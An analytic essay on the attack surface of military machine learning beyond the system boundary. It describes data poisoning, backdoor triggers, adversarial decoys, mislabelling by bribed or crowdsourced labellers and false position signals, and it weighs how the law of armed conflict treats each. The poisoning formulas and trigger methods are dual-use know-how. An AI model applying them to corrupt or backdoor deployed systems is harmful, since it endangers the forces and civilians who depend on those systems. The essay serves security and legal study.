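# Machine learning's attack surface outside the system boundary and indirect interference with military assets

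## System boundaries, attack surfaces and what lies outside them

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers who want a program to tell a tank from a truck collect pictures of both, label each picture, and run an algorithm that adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's answers mostly match the labels. They call the finished program a model. Few organisations produce everything that goes into a model. They buy data, download models that strangers have trained, and point sensors at places where other people can move objects around.

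A system's attack surface is the set of points where someone could enter the system, affect it or extract data from it. Herpig (2019) mapped the attack surface of machine learning in *Securing Artificial Intelligence*, written for the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. He concluded that part of it lies in the "outside world", beyond the direct control of the people who train a model and the people who run it. He expected this part to be especially important for armed forces, since companies and universities do the leading research and data collection. A surface is the edge of something, so it is not obvious how part of a system's attack surface can lie outside the system.

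In a hypothetical case, an air force wants a surveillance drone that recognises military vehicles. Its engineers download a general-purpose vision model from a public website. They buy aerial photographs from a commercial seller and hire a contractor to label which ones show tanks, trucks or missile launchers. They train the model further on their own servers and load the result onto the drone's computer. In flight, the model processes images from the drone's camera, and other software uses position data from a commercial provider to place each detection on an analyst's map. Every few months the engineers retrain the model with new pictures, some from the drone's own flights.

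### From training data to a working model

Most models are mathematical functions with adjustable parts. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of security research on machine learning, write such a function as h_θ(x). Here x is the input, which for the drone is the pixels of an image, and θ is the set of numbers, or parameters, that training adjusts. When the examples carry labels, training is a search for the parameters that make the average error small:

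r̂(h) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ_h(xᵢ, yᵢ)

In this formula, n is the number of training images, yᵢ is the label on image i, and ℓ measures how far the model's answer is from that label. The formula doesn't include what was actually on the ground, so if the contractor labels a picture of a launcher "truck", reducing the error makes the model more inclined to answer "truck".

After training, the engineers test the model on images they held back, then deploy it. The parameters now stay fixed, and the model computes an answer for each new image, usually a probability for every class of vehicle. The test result is a guide to performance in the field only if the images in training, testing and use come from the same distribution, or general mix. Papernot and colleagues trace most attacks to an adversary who changes that mix, either in the training data or in what the deployed model receives. They also point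 out that test accuracy is an average, so a model can score very well and still be wrong about rare inputs, which an adversary can search for.

Rather than starting from random parameters, the air force took a model that somebody else had pre-trained and fine-tuned it, adapting it with a smaller and more specific dataset. Herpig (2020) explains in *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain* that this saves a great deal of computing power and data. However, the adapted model keeps much of what the original publisher put into it, possibly including a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

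Developers also can't patch a model as they would ordinary software, because it has no faulty line of code to rewrite. To remove a bias or a manipulation, Herpig writes, they have to rebuild the model with new or changed data, and the flawed model stays in service until they finish. Herpig had already warned in 2019 that if developers reuse the old data because they haven't noticed the problem in them, the new model will have the same flaw.

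Whether any of this is dangerous depends on who might want to exploit it. Papernot and colleagues define a threat model as the adversary's goals and capabilities that a system is designed to defend against, and they argue that security can be measured only relative to that model. For the drone, a reasonable threat model is an opponent who wants launchers to pass unnoticed and cannot break into the air force's network, but can still offer photographs for sale, publish a model, repaint a vehicle or transmit a false signal. Herpig cites Nicolas Papernot and Ian Goodfellow, who judged that, up to 2016, most machine learning was developed on the assumption that there was no opponent.

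### How an attack surface can reach past its boundary

The usual definitions come from the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST places the points of an *attack surface* "on the boundary of a system, a system component, or an environment". It lists "authorization boundary" as a synonym for *system boundary*, which encloses all the components that one official authorises to operate together and excludes connected systems that are authorised separately. The boundary therefore follows administrative responsibility, so a drone in the air and a server in a basement can both lie inside it.

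Armed forces also draw system boundaries for machine learning. The US Department of Defense requires an assessment and an authorisation for every AI system it uses, as its guide to managing AI cybersecurity risks confirms (DoD, 2025). The guide also covers systems that contractors operate for the department. In it, the department warns that an AI system may keep changing while in operation, through new training data or additional models, so a list of components drawn up at authorisation can go out of date.

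NIST calls systems outside the boundary "external systems". The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-20* describes them as systems that an organisation uses without direct control over how their security measures are implemented or assessed, such as systems managed by contractors.

Taken literally, these definitions seem to rule out Herpig's claim. If every point of the attack surface sits on the boundary, none of it can lie in the outside world. NIST's words "or an environment" allow an owner to draw the boundary around a whole setting and so count more points. But even if the air force drew its boundary around the drone, the servers and the contractor's office, the people who took the photographs would still be outside it.

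Distinguishing the point where an input crosses the boundary from the place where somebody altered it resolves the puzzle. A purchased photograph enters the air force's system through the program that loads new data onto the training servers. That program is an entry point on the boundary, as NIST's definition requires. The person who altered the photograph may have done so months earlier, on a computer the air force doesn't know about. Even a firewall that works perfectly will let the photograph through, because the air force ordered it. The "outside world part" of an attack surface consists of entry points on the boundary and the things beyond it that determine what comes through them.

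This is less of a stretch than it may sound, since computer scientists had put the same separation into a formal definition years before. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, start from a system s and its environment E = ⟨U, D, T⟩. U is a user, whom they cast as the adversary, D is a shared store of data, and T is the set of other systems around s. The attack surface of s is then a triple ⟨M, C, I⟩:

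- M is the set of entry and exit points, the pieces of the program through which data come in or go out.
- C is the set of channels, such as network connections.
- I is the set of untrusted data items: lasting items, such as files, that s reads from the store or writes to it and that the adversary can reach too.

The store D belongs to the environment, not to s, so an item can be part of the attack surface of s while lying outside s. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) describes the simplest case, in which an attacker writes to a file that the system later reads. The drone's purchased photographs and its downloaded model are files of this kind. A repainted launcher also fits the scheme. It resembles what Manadhata and Wing call transient data, which the adversary sends directly into the system through an entry point, in this case the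 camera.

They also count indirect entry points, which receive outside data only through another part of the program. On the training servers, the program that loads the photographs is a direct entry point, and the training algorithm that uses them is an indirect one. Such chains are hard to trace even in ordinary software. When Manadhata and colleagues measured two mail servers and two file-transfer programs, they found no tool that could identify indirect entry points automatically, and they described their results as underestimates.

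Their measurement scores each item by dividing the damage an attacker could do with it by the effort of getting to use it, then adds up the scores separately for M, C and I. Weighting the items is sensible, since a plain count would treat trivial and serious openings alike. But the scoring rules suit machine learning badly. A data item's damage score depends on its type. A file ranks above a registry entry (a stored software setting) because a file can contain executable code, but a photograph with no code in it can still shift a model's parameters. Effort depends on the access rights an attacker has to acquire, although an attacker can park a repainted lorry in a field without any.

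Manadhata and Wing prove a result that carries over to machine learning: if two similar systems run in the same environment and all else is equal, more potential attacks exist against the one with the larger attack surface. They also state explicitly that a large attack surface does not mean that a system has many vulnerabilities. That caution applies to Herpig's description of the attack surface of machine learning as "vast and partially uncontrollable". Even if the description is right, it concerns opportunities for attack, and experiments would have to show how many of them an attacker could turn into a working attack.

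### Herpig's three zones

Herpig divides the whole process into three zones according to who has control. In the training environment and the deployment environment, where the finished model runs, the defender has legitimate control over the model's inner workings and can generally install security measures. The outside world is everything that neither the trainer nor the deployer directly controls. The trainer and deployer can be different organisations, and Herpig points out that the deployer may then know nothing about how securely the model was trained.

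In Herpig's account, inputs start in the outside world as the things themselves, such as stop signs, road markings, images or even a computer game. The sensors that turn a stop sign into a digital picture belong to a separate stage, input processing, which he places in the deployment environment. For the drone, the boundary therefore lies roughly at the camera lens, with the paint on a launcher outside it and the camera inside.

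Pre-trained models are also outside the system boundary. Anyone who can download one can alter it and share the altered copy. Some suppliers keep the model on their own computers and let customers query it over the internet, and Herpig places these services outside the boundary too. The supplier then becomes responsible for several of the customer's security concerns, but the model does not necessarily become safer.

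Data acquisition lies where the outside world meets the training environment. An owner can gather data directly or through brokers and other third parties, and every party that handles the data has an opportunity to change, delete or add to it. Doing so to steer the resulting model is called data poisoning. An adversary may also benefit from just reading the data. If the training photographs include almost no launchers under snow, for example, an adversary who sees this learns where the model is likely to fail. Data files can also carry ordinary malware into the training servers. Herpig treats data in the owner's storage as part of the training environment, meaning that the owner has more control over them there, though they are not necessarily more secure.

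Some models keep learning after deployment, and this online learning takes place where the deployment environment meets the outside world. Herpig gives the example of a program that monitors a company's network, learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything unusual. An attacker could switch on a few more computers every Saturday at four in the morning until the program treated activity at that hour as normal. The drone's model does not learn in flight, but retraining it on the drone's own footage gives attackers a slower way to do the same thing, because whatever the camera records in spring can be in the training data by autumn.

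The last stage is output, when something acts on the model's answer. An alarm on a screen in the same network stays inside the deployment environment, but a command to a car's brakes leaves it, and an attacker outside could disable the brakes or send back a false report that the car is slowing down. The drone's detections go to an analyst's map, so they stay inside. If the drone turned by itself to follow each launcher it detected, anyone watching from the ground could see its output in its movements.

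The stage an attacker targets affects how far the damage spreads. In Herpig's stop-sign example, altering one sign affects the cars that pass it, while altering the images a car maker buys, or the pre-trained model it starts from, may create a weakness in every car that uses the resulting model.

### Rented computers, trusted chips and the supply chain

In 2019 Herpig counted a cloud service as part of the training environment because the customer still controls the model's inner workings. This choice narrows what counts as outside the system. Yet the customer does not run the provider's data centre or hire its staff, and Herpig acknowledges that the power to install security measures varies with such services. His 2020 paper describes the customer's control over outsourced training as indirect, exercised through contracts. Under NIST's terms, a cloud service with its own authorisation falls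 outside the customer's boundary. It seems best to treat rented training as a case between inside and outside.

Herpig makes the other choice in a footnote, where he assumes that hardware, and software not specific to machine learning, have not been compromised. He explains that nearly all of it comes from outside suppliers at some point, so without the assumption almost everything would count as the outside world. This simplification keeps the map readable but is not evidence that chips and operating systems are uncompromised. The boundary between general software and software specific to machine learning is also hard to maintain. The paper lists programming libraries, the ready-made code that developers build on, as part of the supply chain specific to machine learning, and it mentions malicious libraries as a way into the training environment.

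The 2020 paper brings much of this back in by defining the machine-learning supply chain as the data, tools, services, software and hardware required to develop a model. On the data side, Herpig follows the chain from collection through brokers to labelling and storage. The training side includes code libraries, pre-trained models, the training itself, later adjustments and storage of the finished model. Commercial platforms can supply any of these stages, and specialised chips underlie them all. The chain also includes conventional computers, because an attacker who tricks a developer out of a password can reach the model without knowing anything about machine learning.

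The supply chain and the outside world only partly overlap. The air force's own training run is part of the supply chain but lies inside the system boundary. The launcher in the field is in the outside world but is not part of the supply chain as Herpig defines it, because his definition ends when the model is ready to deploy. He makes an exception for online learning, where the model takes in training data while it is running.

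Official definitions of the supply chain have since come close to Herpig's. October guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), co-sealed by the US National Security Agency and agencies from six other countries, lists training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. The directorate's May guidance on data security (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025) goes further than Herpig by including the data that a system uses in operation. By that definition, the drone's position feed is also part of the supply chain. MITRE's *SAFE-AI*, a method for assessing the security of AI systems, likewise attributes the additional attack surface to the dependence on data and learning, and names third-party libraries and pre-trained models of unclear origin as a further concern.

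Herpig also points out in the 2020 paper that attacks far up the supply chain are mostly untargeted, because someone who tampers with a public dataset or a free model does not usually know who will use it. Targeting becomes easier after labelling, when the data belong to one developer's project, but by then the attacker generally needs access to that developer or to one of its service providers. The points in the supply chain that are easiest to reach therefore tend to be the hardest from which to target a particular air force, although Herpig grants that an attacker with enough resources and intelligence could aim at a chosen victim even from far upstream.

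### What the drone's owner controls

The table applies these distinctions to the drone, on Herpig's assumption that the makers of its ordinary hardware and software are honest.

| Part | Does the air force control it? | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded vision model | No, its publisher did until the download | Outside world |
| Purchased photographs | No, the seller and the photographers did until delivery | Outside world, entering through data acquisition |
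| Labels on the photographs | Only through its contract with the labelling firm | Outside world, entering through data acquisition |
| Further training on its own servers | Yes | Training environment |
| Camera, onboard computer and installed model | Yes | Deployment environment |
| Vehicles and terrain in view of the camera | No | Outside world |
| Commercial position feed | Only through its contract with the provider, and not the signal on its way | Outside world |
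| Detections on the analyst's map | Yes | Deployment environment |

The labels are the hardest row to classify. The air force instructs the labelling firm and can require background checks or secure computers in the contract, so it has more influence over the firm than over a stranger's website. But its engineers do not configure the firm's machines or watch its staff at work, so NIST's wording on external systems fits the firm well. The Defense Department's guide covers contractors who operate an AI system for the department, which arguably excludes a firm that only marks up photographs. Outsourcing of this kind is common because preparing data is slow and unpopular work. In a 2016 survey cited by Herpig, data scientists reported spending 80 per cent of their time on it, and most did not enjoy it.

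## What indirect interference is, and the argument that it threatens military systems

Indirect interference means deliberately changing what a system does by altering something it will take in, without breaking into the system. For example, an opponent might sell an air force doctored photographs, hoping that the air force's drone will then overlook missile launchers. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024), a legal study of countermeasures against military AI, describes the opponent as gaining some control over how a system behaves without ever controlling the system itself.

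Several other ways of disrupting a military system look similar to indirect interference. Hacking a drone's radio link and flying it away is an intrusion. An air force engineer who uses authorised access to corrupt a model on the training servers is an insider saboteur. Jamming drowns out a signal, so the system loses an input, whereas in indirect interference it keeps receiving an input that somebody has changed. Accidental errors in data can do just as much damage, and Herpig notes that a robust system has to withstand accidents as well as attacks, though the defences may differ. Propaganda and false reports change what people believe rather than what a machine does. Kwik recalls that in the Second World War the British sent Germany false intelligence reports that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake.

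The same attack can be an intrusion for one organization and indirect interference for another. If an attacker hacks the photo seller's computers and alters the pictures stored on them, the seller has suffered an intrusion, but the air force has suffered indirect interference because the attacker never entered its systems.

### Hard cases

A decoy counts as indirect interference only if its builders meant it, at least in part, to fool software. A decoy tank built only with human observers in mind doesn't count, even though a drone's model may well take it for a real tank, because its builders changed the drone's behaviour by accident. Armies that build decoys today presumably expect both people and software to look at them, so those decoys do count. A decoy tuned to fool a classifier also counts, and it may not even look like a tank. In 2017 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology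 3D-printed a turtle that anyone would recognise as a turtle. Google's image classifier labelled it a rifle with about 90 per cent certainty, Kwik reports, even when they turned it around.

Someone who edits a public dataset is interfering indirectly if they aim to change the models that others will train on it, even if they don't know which models those will be. Vandalizing the dataset for fun produces bad data but isn't indirect interference, because the vandal doesn't have that aim.

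The bribed labeller is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether the labeller works inside the air force's boundary. If the labeller works at an outside firm, they mislabel data that the air force will later take in, so the bribe is a means of indirect interference. If the air force employs the labeller to work on its own servers, the same wrong labels are insider sabotage.

Ships broadcast their positions by radio, and a false broadcast counts as indirect interference even if the sender only wants to mislead a human officer looking at a map. The officer cannot see a radio message, so the sender has to change what the tracking system displays. The definition therefore also covers tracking systems that don't use machine learning.

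A supplier interferes indirectly if it secretly and deliberately replaces its model with a worse one, but not if it switches off the service, because switching it off withholds an input without altering anything.

### Herpig's argument about military assets

Herpig makes his argument about military assets in a single paragraph. He says civilians lead in research and data collection, mainly in the United States and China, and infers that the surface for interfering indirectly with military assets is "possibly vast" and that defending it thoroughly "might create an immense challenge". He thinks the problem is worse for all other countries, which may depend on one of those two for their armed forces' machine learning.

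He is more careful here than elsewhere. Earlier in the same paper he calls the attack surface of machine learning in general vast, with no "possibly". The paragraph also cites no attack on a military system, so it is best to read it as an argument from how the field is organised. Herpig doesn't set the argument out in steps, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Military machine learning depends on sources its owner does not control.
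2. Other people can alter those sources, often more cheaply than they could break into the system.
3. Some of these alterations survive until the system is in use, and change what it does in a way that helps the attacker.
4. The owner can neither secure the sources nor reliably recognise altered material.

If all four hold, the attack surface is large and its owner cannot fully defend it.

On the first premise, civilian leadership in research does not show that any particular weapon contains civilian data or models. Kwik partly fills this gap. He writes that there are plenty of labelled pictures of dogs but few of infantry fighting vehicles. Developers who are short of data take shortcuts, such as using public datasets, hiring outside labellers or fine-tuning someone else's model. The Pentagon, for example, has used gig workers to label data for its drones. But an army that finds no usable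 pictures of enemy vehicles on the market may have to take its own, which would give it control of the data.

Herpig's claim about resources is weaker than the one in the premise. He says only that less resource-intensive attacks "might" take place in the outside world. He adds that such attacks work better if the attacker has also learned the model's weaknesses from inside the training environment, so the attacks that need the fewest resources may not be the most effective.

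An advocate of data poisoning gives some support to this doubt. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), by the US Army lawyer Aaron Conti, urges the United States to poison its opponents' training data in secret. It appeared in Articles of War, a forum of the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. Conti considers poisoning cheap compared with defending against it. But he expects it to succeed best through a compromised engineer who works for the opponent, a method he also rates as the riskiest and most difficult. This method is insider sabotage, which indirect interference would make unnecessary if the premise held without qualification.

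The argument depends mostly on its third premise. An altered photograph has to get past the owner's checks, keep its influence through training and testing, and then produce an error the attacker wants. Kwik argues that the more specific the desired error, the harder it is to cause. Making a weapon fire on its own side while ignoring the attacker's troops may require a backdoor. Lowering its accuracy in some unspecified way is easier, and may be enough if the owner loses faith in the weapon and withdraws it. Conti warns against promising that corrupted data will "ensure misidentification", and prefers to say that it may make misidentification more likely. Even so, a general would surely want to make enemy drones somewhat less reliable.

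The fourth premise is that the owner can neither secure the sources nor recognise altered material. The first part is nearly true by the definition of "outside world", though a contract may give the owner some influence. The second part is an empirical matter. Herpig expects recognition to be difficult, because a wrong answer can come from bias in unaltered data as well as from an attack. Conti, however, believes that China and Russia are developing defences such as dataset validation, anomaly detection and monitoring of models in use, and he concedes that these make sustained poisoning harder.

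The conclusion that armed forces cannot "fully" defend their systems is easy to grant but not very informative, because hardly anybody can fully defend any complicated system. It would be far more worrying if armed forces could not defend their systems well enough to rely on them. Whether they can depends mainly on how many alterations survive and how often owners catch them.

### Why a large surface is not yet a large risk

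An attack surface measures opportunity, while risk also depends on who tries, how often they succeed and what it costs the victim. A rough estimate of the expected loss over some period is

R = Σ aᵢ · sᵢ · hᵢ

Here aᵢ is the number of attempts the owner expects at entry point i, sᵢ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and hᵢ is the average harm when it does. The size of the surface is only the number of terms in the sum. If attempts and harm are the same at every point, a thousand points where one attempt in a million succeeds together contribute a hundredth as much as one point where one attempt in ten succeeds. Adding an entry point never lowers the sum, so a larger surface is still worse, other things being equal.

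Owners estimate these quantities by threat modelling. Herpig expects different opponents to attack different points. A criminal might hold the deployed system to ransom, a rival company might steal the model, and a military unit might manipulate an autonomous weapon's input to evade it. Armed forces have reason to expect determined attempts because their opponents may include the world's most powerful militaries. The harm could also be large, since one compromised system may mislead others that depend on it. However, Herpig notes that deployed systems usually have redundant safety features, which make complete failure unlikely. These considerations help owners estimate a and h, but they can only estimate s from experiments and incidents.

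### When poisoning or fooling a model is an attack

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, restricts how parties to a conflict may fight. Its strictest duties apply to "attacks". An attacker must aim only at military objectives, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and must take precautions to reduce civilian harm. An operation short of an attack still requires constant care to spare civilians, but Kwik points out that those conducting it do not have to weigh incidental civilian harm against military advantage.

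Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. Printing a pattern on a T-shirt or mislabelling a photograph is not violent in itself, so lawyers look at the consequences the actor intended or could expect. States disagree about which consequences are enough. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, found 24 states that mention the notion of attack in their published positions on cyber operations. Six lean towards requiring physical harm, 12 take a broader view that can include a loss of functionality, and six have not committed themselves. Israel, for instance, would count shutting down the power at a military airfield as an attack if this was expected to make an aircraft crash. Germany does not require physical harm and includes harm to information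 stored on a system.

Suppose poisoned photographs have left the drone unable to detect launchers, though it still flies and reports tanks and trucks. This is probably not an attack on the narrow reading, unless the poisoner expected physical harm to follow. On the broader reading, the answer depends on whether a blind spot amounts to a loss of functionality, and the published positions don't settle that.

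Kwik proposes to classify such acts by what the person responsible wants and can foresee. He distinguishes five strategies:

| What the interfering side wants | Example | Is it an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| The system harms its owner's forces | A poisoned model takes the owner's tanks for enemy tanks | Yes |
| The system harms civilians | A sentry gun takes villagers' bags for weapons | Yes |
| The system wastes its fire, no matter on what | A drone swarm shoots at barrels, trees or buses | If harm was reasonably foreseeable |
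| The system misses something | Soldiers wear a patch that hides them from a classifier | Usually not |
| The system makes more errors of any kind | Poisoned data lower its general accuracy | If harm was reasonably foreseeable |

Hiding from a classifier is usually not an "attack", though this depends on how broadly one reads the term. Kwik allows that it might count as one if it damaged the owner's military capacity seriously enough. Even then, the required precautions would be easy to take, since a weapon that fires less often adds little danger for civilians.

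Kwik describes a fictional case in *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Articles of War, 2024). Alpha occupies a town and guards it with AI-controlled sentry guns. Its opponent, Beta, has printed turtle figurines that the guns will classify as rifles, and a vendor hands them out at the market. The guns kill dozens of civilians. Beta never took control of the guns, and Alpha had no reason to suspect a toy. Kwik concludes that Beta itself carried out an attack through Alpha's guns and broke the prohibition on attacking civilians.

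Poisoning is less likely than a backdoor to qualify as an attack in Kwik's analysis, because its effects are harder to foresee. Someone who poisons a dataset usually can't foresee when, where or how the owner will use the resulting model, while someone who holds the trigger to a backdoor can choose when and where to activate it. This is a sensible way to apply foreseeability, but it awkwardly gives attackers fewer duties the less they know about the effects. Kwik's partial answer is that careless poisoning may still breach the general duty of constant care.

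The *Oslo Manual* (2020), an unofficial restatement of the law by a group of experts, would leave more of the responsibility with the weapon's owner. It shifts an attacker's duties to a hacker who chooses the targets or intends indiscriminate strikes. If the hacker merely foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate, those duties seem to stay with the owner. Kwik would shift them in that case too, because the owner often can't notice the tampering beforehand.

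William Boothby, a former senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force, distinguishes taking control of a weapon from deflecting it in *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026). He sees a strong argument that a state becomes the attacker if it takes over an incoming missile and uses it against the side that fired it. If the state only makes the missile miss, without choosing a new target, the side that fired it probably remains the attacker. Boothby expects the many cases in between to be difficult. Most indirect interference with a weapon's machine-learning model probably falls among them, because it steers the weapon more than deflection does but doesn't take control of it.

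Owners keep some duties no matter who the attacker is. Kwik holds that they must monitor their systems, intervene when unexpected dangers to civilians appear and make the systems resilient, as far as they can foresee and identify the tampering. An owner who recklessly approves a model built from unsafe data is easier to blame than one who took all reasonable steps and still missed a sophisticated backdoor. Armed forces therefore have a legal reason to care where their data come from, even though they don't control the sources.

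### Lawful ruses and perfidy

Most deception in war is lawful. Armies may use camouflage, decoys and false signals, which lawyers call ruses. A pattern that makes a launcher look like empty ground to the drone's model is a ruse. Perfidy, by contrast, means inviting an adversary to believe that the law requires them to protect someone or something, intending to betray that confidence. Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary in this way, for example by pretending to surrender or misusing the red cross. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, and they dispute how much harm an act must cause to be prohibited.

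Perfidy is difficult to apply to a classifier because a classifier has no beliefs. In 2024, Kwik preferred to read "adversary" to mean a human being, since a machine only executes its programming. On that view, fooling an autonomous weapon into treating soldiers as Red Cross staff would not be perfidy. The case for perfidy would be easier to make if a human operator called off a strike because the system's output had misled them.

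Two years later, Kwik reached the opposite conclusion in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2026), written with Samuel White and Dora Velenczei. They imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits the codes of a humanitarian mission. The enemy's surveillance system classifies the convoy as medical, and a second system withholds fire. The convoy then launches attack drones that cause human casualties. The three lawyers argue that existing law already prohibits this, because a protected signal led the enemy's system to withhold fire, just as it would have led a soldier to. They limit the claim to deliberate deception by the people who design or direct the deceiving system.

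White, Kwik and Velenczei's best argument is that the more faithfully an army's machines respect protected signs, the easier they are to exploit. If exploiting them were lawful, armies would have a reason to make their systems ignore the signs, which would endanger real ambulances. The weak point is the treaty's wording, which refers to confidence and belief. They reply that the rule exists to keep protective signs reliable, whether a person or a machine reads them. This is persuasive for a copied medical code. They would treat random-looking noise that a classifier happens to label "medical convoy" the same way, but their reply seems less persuasive there because the noise doesn't make any public sign less credible. Still, armies that had lost troops to such noise might make their systems less likely to hold fire.

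Intention may also be hard to establish. Kwik observes that people who try out a pattern on an enemy system often cannot see which label it produces. They may know only that the system ignores their soldiers, not whether it classifies them as Red Cross staff or does not detect them at all. He also asks whether making a system detect nonexistent civilians on a roof, so that it calls off a strike, amounts to using human shields. His first instinct is that it does not, since it puts no real civilians in danger.

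### Civilian data, and poisoning before a war

If data are an "object" in the legal sense, altering them can itself be an attack, and civilian datasets are protected from attack unless they become military objectives. Biggio and Kastelic found only 11 states with a published view on this. Seven regard data as an object, two do not, and two want further study. The narrower view, that an object must be visible and tangible, rests on the ordinary meaning of the word and on a 1987 commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), according to *Military objectives* by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence research centre in Tallinn. In *Military Objectives 2.0*, Mačák argues instead for a progressive interpretation that includes computer data. The ICRC now maintains that denying essential civilian data, such as medical or tax records, the protection given to civilian objects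 would defeat the purpose of the law.

This disagreement matters especially for indirect interference because many of the sources Herpig worries about are civilian. Suppose someone poisons a public collection of aerial photographs to interfere with one air force's drone, and a disaster-relief agency trains on the same collection. If data are an object, the poisoner would have to show that the collection makes an effective contribution to military action and that corrupting it offers a definite military advantage. If data are not an object, the collection itself lacks that protection, and the legality of the poisoning depends largely on whether the poisoner could expect damage elsewhere.

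The law of armed conflict may not apply when data is poisoned. Samuel White argues in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that data poisoning is mainly a peacetime activity, and that harm during a later war does not bring the earlier act under that law. He also distinguishes it from classic sabotage, such as putting bad petrol in an armoured vehicle, which has limited effects on civilians. Poisoned data can spread through datasets that civilian and military systems share, and may be impossible to remove completely. White looks for restraint in the Martens Clause, an old provision that appeals to principles of humanity in cases the treaties don't cover, but he admits that the orthodox view confines the clause to armed conflict as well.

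Some American lawyers see the early timing as an opportunity. In Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, Gary Corn and Eric Jensen classify data poisoning as cyber sabotage and consider using it as a non-forcible way to slow China's AI development. Conti would run it as covert action under US law, which requires a formal decision by the president and notice to Congress. He accepts that the law of armed conflict does not bind such operations in peacetime but wants planners to follow its principles anyway, by targeting models that serve military purposes, such as identifying vehicles, and leaving civilian infrastructure alone. He also notes that an opponent might keep using a degraded system and blame the United States when it killed civilians.

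To limit that danger, Conti recommends triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. Poisoning a model to respond to such a trigger creates a backdoor, the kind of tampering that Kwik considers most likely to count as an attack. A precise trigger helps protect civilians, but it also gives the poisoner more control over the result, and therefore more of an attacker's responsibility if someone uses the trigger in a war.

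## Training data collected or labelled by others

Labelled pictures of military equipment are scarce, so armed forces are tempted to use pictures, text and labels that others have produced. In *The Battle with Data* (2022), the US Marine Corps officer Ryan Whitty points out that the alternative, setting up their own system for gathering and labelling data, takes time and money.

### Where the data come from

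Civilian developers usually start from large public datasets and pre-trained models. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, report that this practice is spreading to military applications, because building a detector without such help is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. At TNO, a Dutch research organisation, for example, they found no large public dataset of military vehicles, so they collected 1,456 images from online sources and labelled 2,438 objects as civilian cars, military trucks or military tanks. They then fine-tuned detectors pre-trained by others. Their dataset was for research, not a weapon, but an air force short of images would face the same choice.

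Armies can also buy data. Herpig doubts that a data broker would deliberately sell manipulated datasets, since that would be bad for business. But a broker may know little about what happened to its data before it acquired it, or how its customers will use it. Herpig imagines somebody photographing traffic signs for an app for learner drivers. Nobody protects the pictures against sabotage, because little depends on them, and years later a car maker uses them to train a self-driving car. Photographs of military parades could similarly end up in a drone's training data.

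Developers of language models depend on outsiders even more. They pre-train on more text from the public web than anyone could read, and an army that adopts such a model also takes on the effects of that text.

An enemy can influence even the recordings an air force makes with its own sensors, because it decides what is in front of them. Whitty suggests using camouflage consistently, so that a vehicle looks different in battle from how it looks in the opponent's training data. Repainting an aircraft in a slightly different shade might be enough, and hiding new equipment in closed hangars would prevent the opponent from photographing it. Whitty supports the idea with civilian experiments on stop signs and image patches, not with a military trial. Liezenga and colleagues describe a more active version, in which an army attaches printed patches to vehicles or buildings that it expects the other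 side to record.

Labelling involves still more people. The Pentagon has used gig workers to label drone data, as Kwik reported, and commercial platforms split such work among large numbers of strangers. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) considers these platforms cheap to abuse. They combine the answers of several workers on the assumption that the workers are reliable, and a saboteur can hide a few wrong labels among many correct ones. Hershkovitz cites research that classed 25 to 35 per cent of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, as suspicious or unreliable, and infers that a coordinated 3 to 5 per cent of labellers could significantly change a model. Coordinated errors probably do more damage than careless ones, which partly cancel out. But the Mechanical Turk figures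 measure carelessness rather than sabotage, so an air force can't use them to estimate how many bribed labellers it could tolerate.

### How poisoned examples change a model

A data poisoner leaves the training procedure alone. The owner still searches for the parameters that make the average error small, but some of the examples now pull the search towards parameters the poisoner prefers. This gives a two-level optimisation problem. On the upper level, the attacker chooses a set P of k poisoned examples:

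choose P to minimise A(θ̂(P))

On the lower level, the owner trains on the clean and poisoned examples together:

θ̂(P) = the θ that minimises (1/(n + k)) · [Σ ℓ(h_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σ ℓ(h_θ(x′ⱼ), y′ⱼ)]

The first sum runs over the n clean examples and the second over the k poisoned ones. As before, ℓ measures the error on one example. A measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, so the attacker succeeds if the owner, in reducing error, also makes A small. To solve the problem exactly, the attacker would have to repeat the owner's training for every candidate set P, using clean data they have probably never seen, so real attackers have to approximate. Hershkovitz notes that methods which search for the best poison tend to be more powerful than simple rules of thumb but need more computing.

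What goes into A depends on the attacker's aim:

- For general degradation, A falls as the model's average error on ordinary pictures rises. The drone becomes worse at recognising everything.
- For a targeted error, A measures the distance from a wrong answer on particular inputs. The drone might mistake one type of launcher for a truck and otherwise work normally.
- For a backdoor, A combines two conditions: any picture containing the trigger should get the attacker's label, and pictures without it should keep their correct labels.

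The usual way to add a trigger to an image is to paste it in. *DETOUR* (2026), a paper on backdoors in object detectors, defines the poisoned image as x′ = x · (1 − m) + t · m, where x is the original image, t is the trigger, and the mask m is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 everywhere else. The attacker does this to a fraction ρ of the training images and changes their labels to the target class. Liezenga and colleagues point out that an attacker has more options with a detector than with a simple classifier, because a detector has to locate objects as well as name them. The detector might give a vehicle the wrong name, put it in the wrong place, miss it entirely or report vehicles that don't exist.

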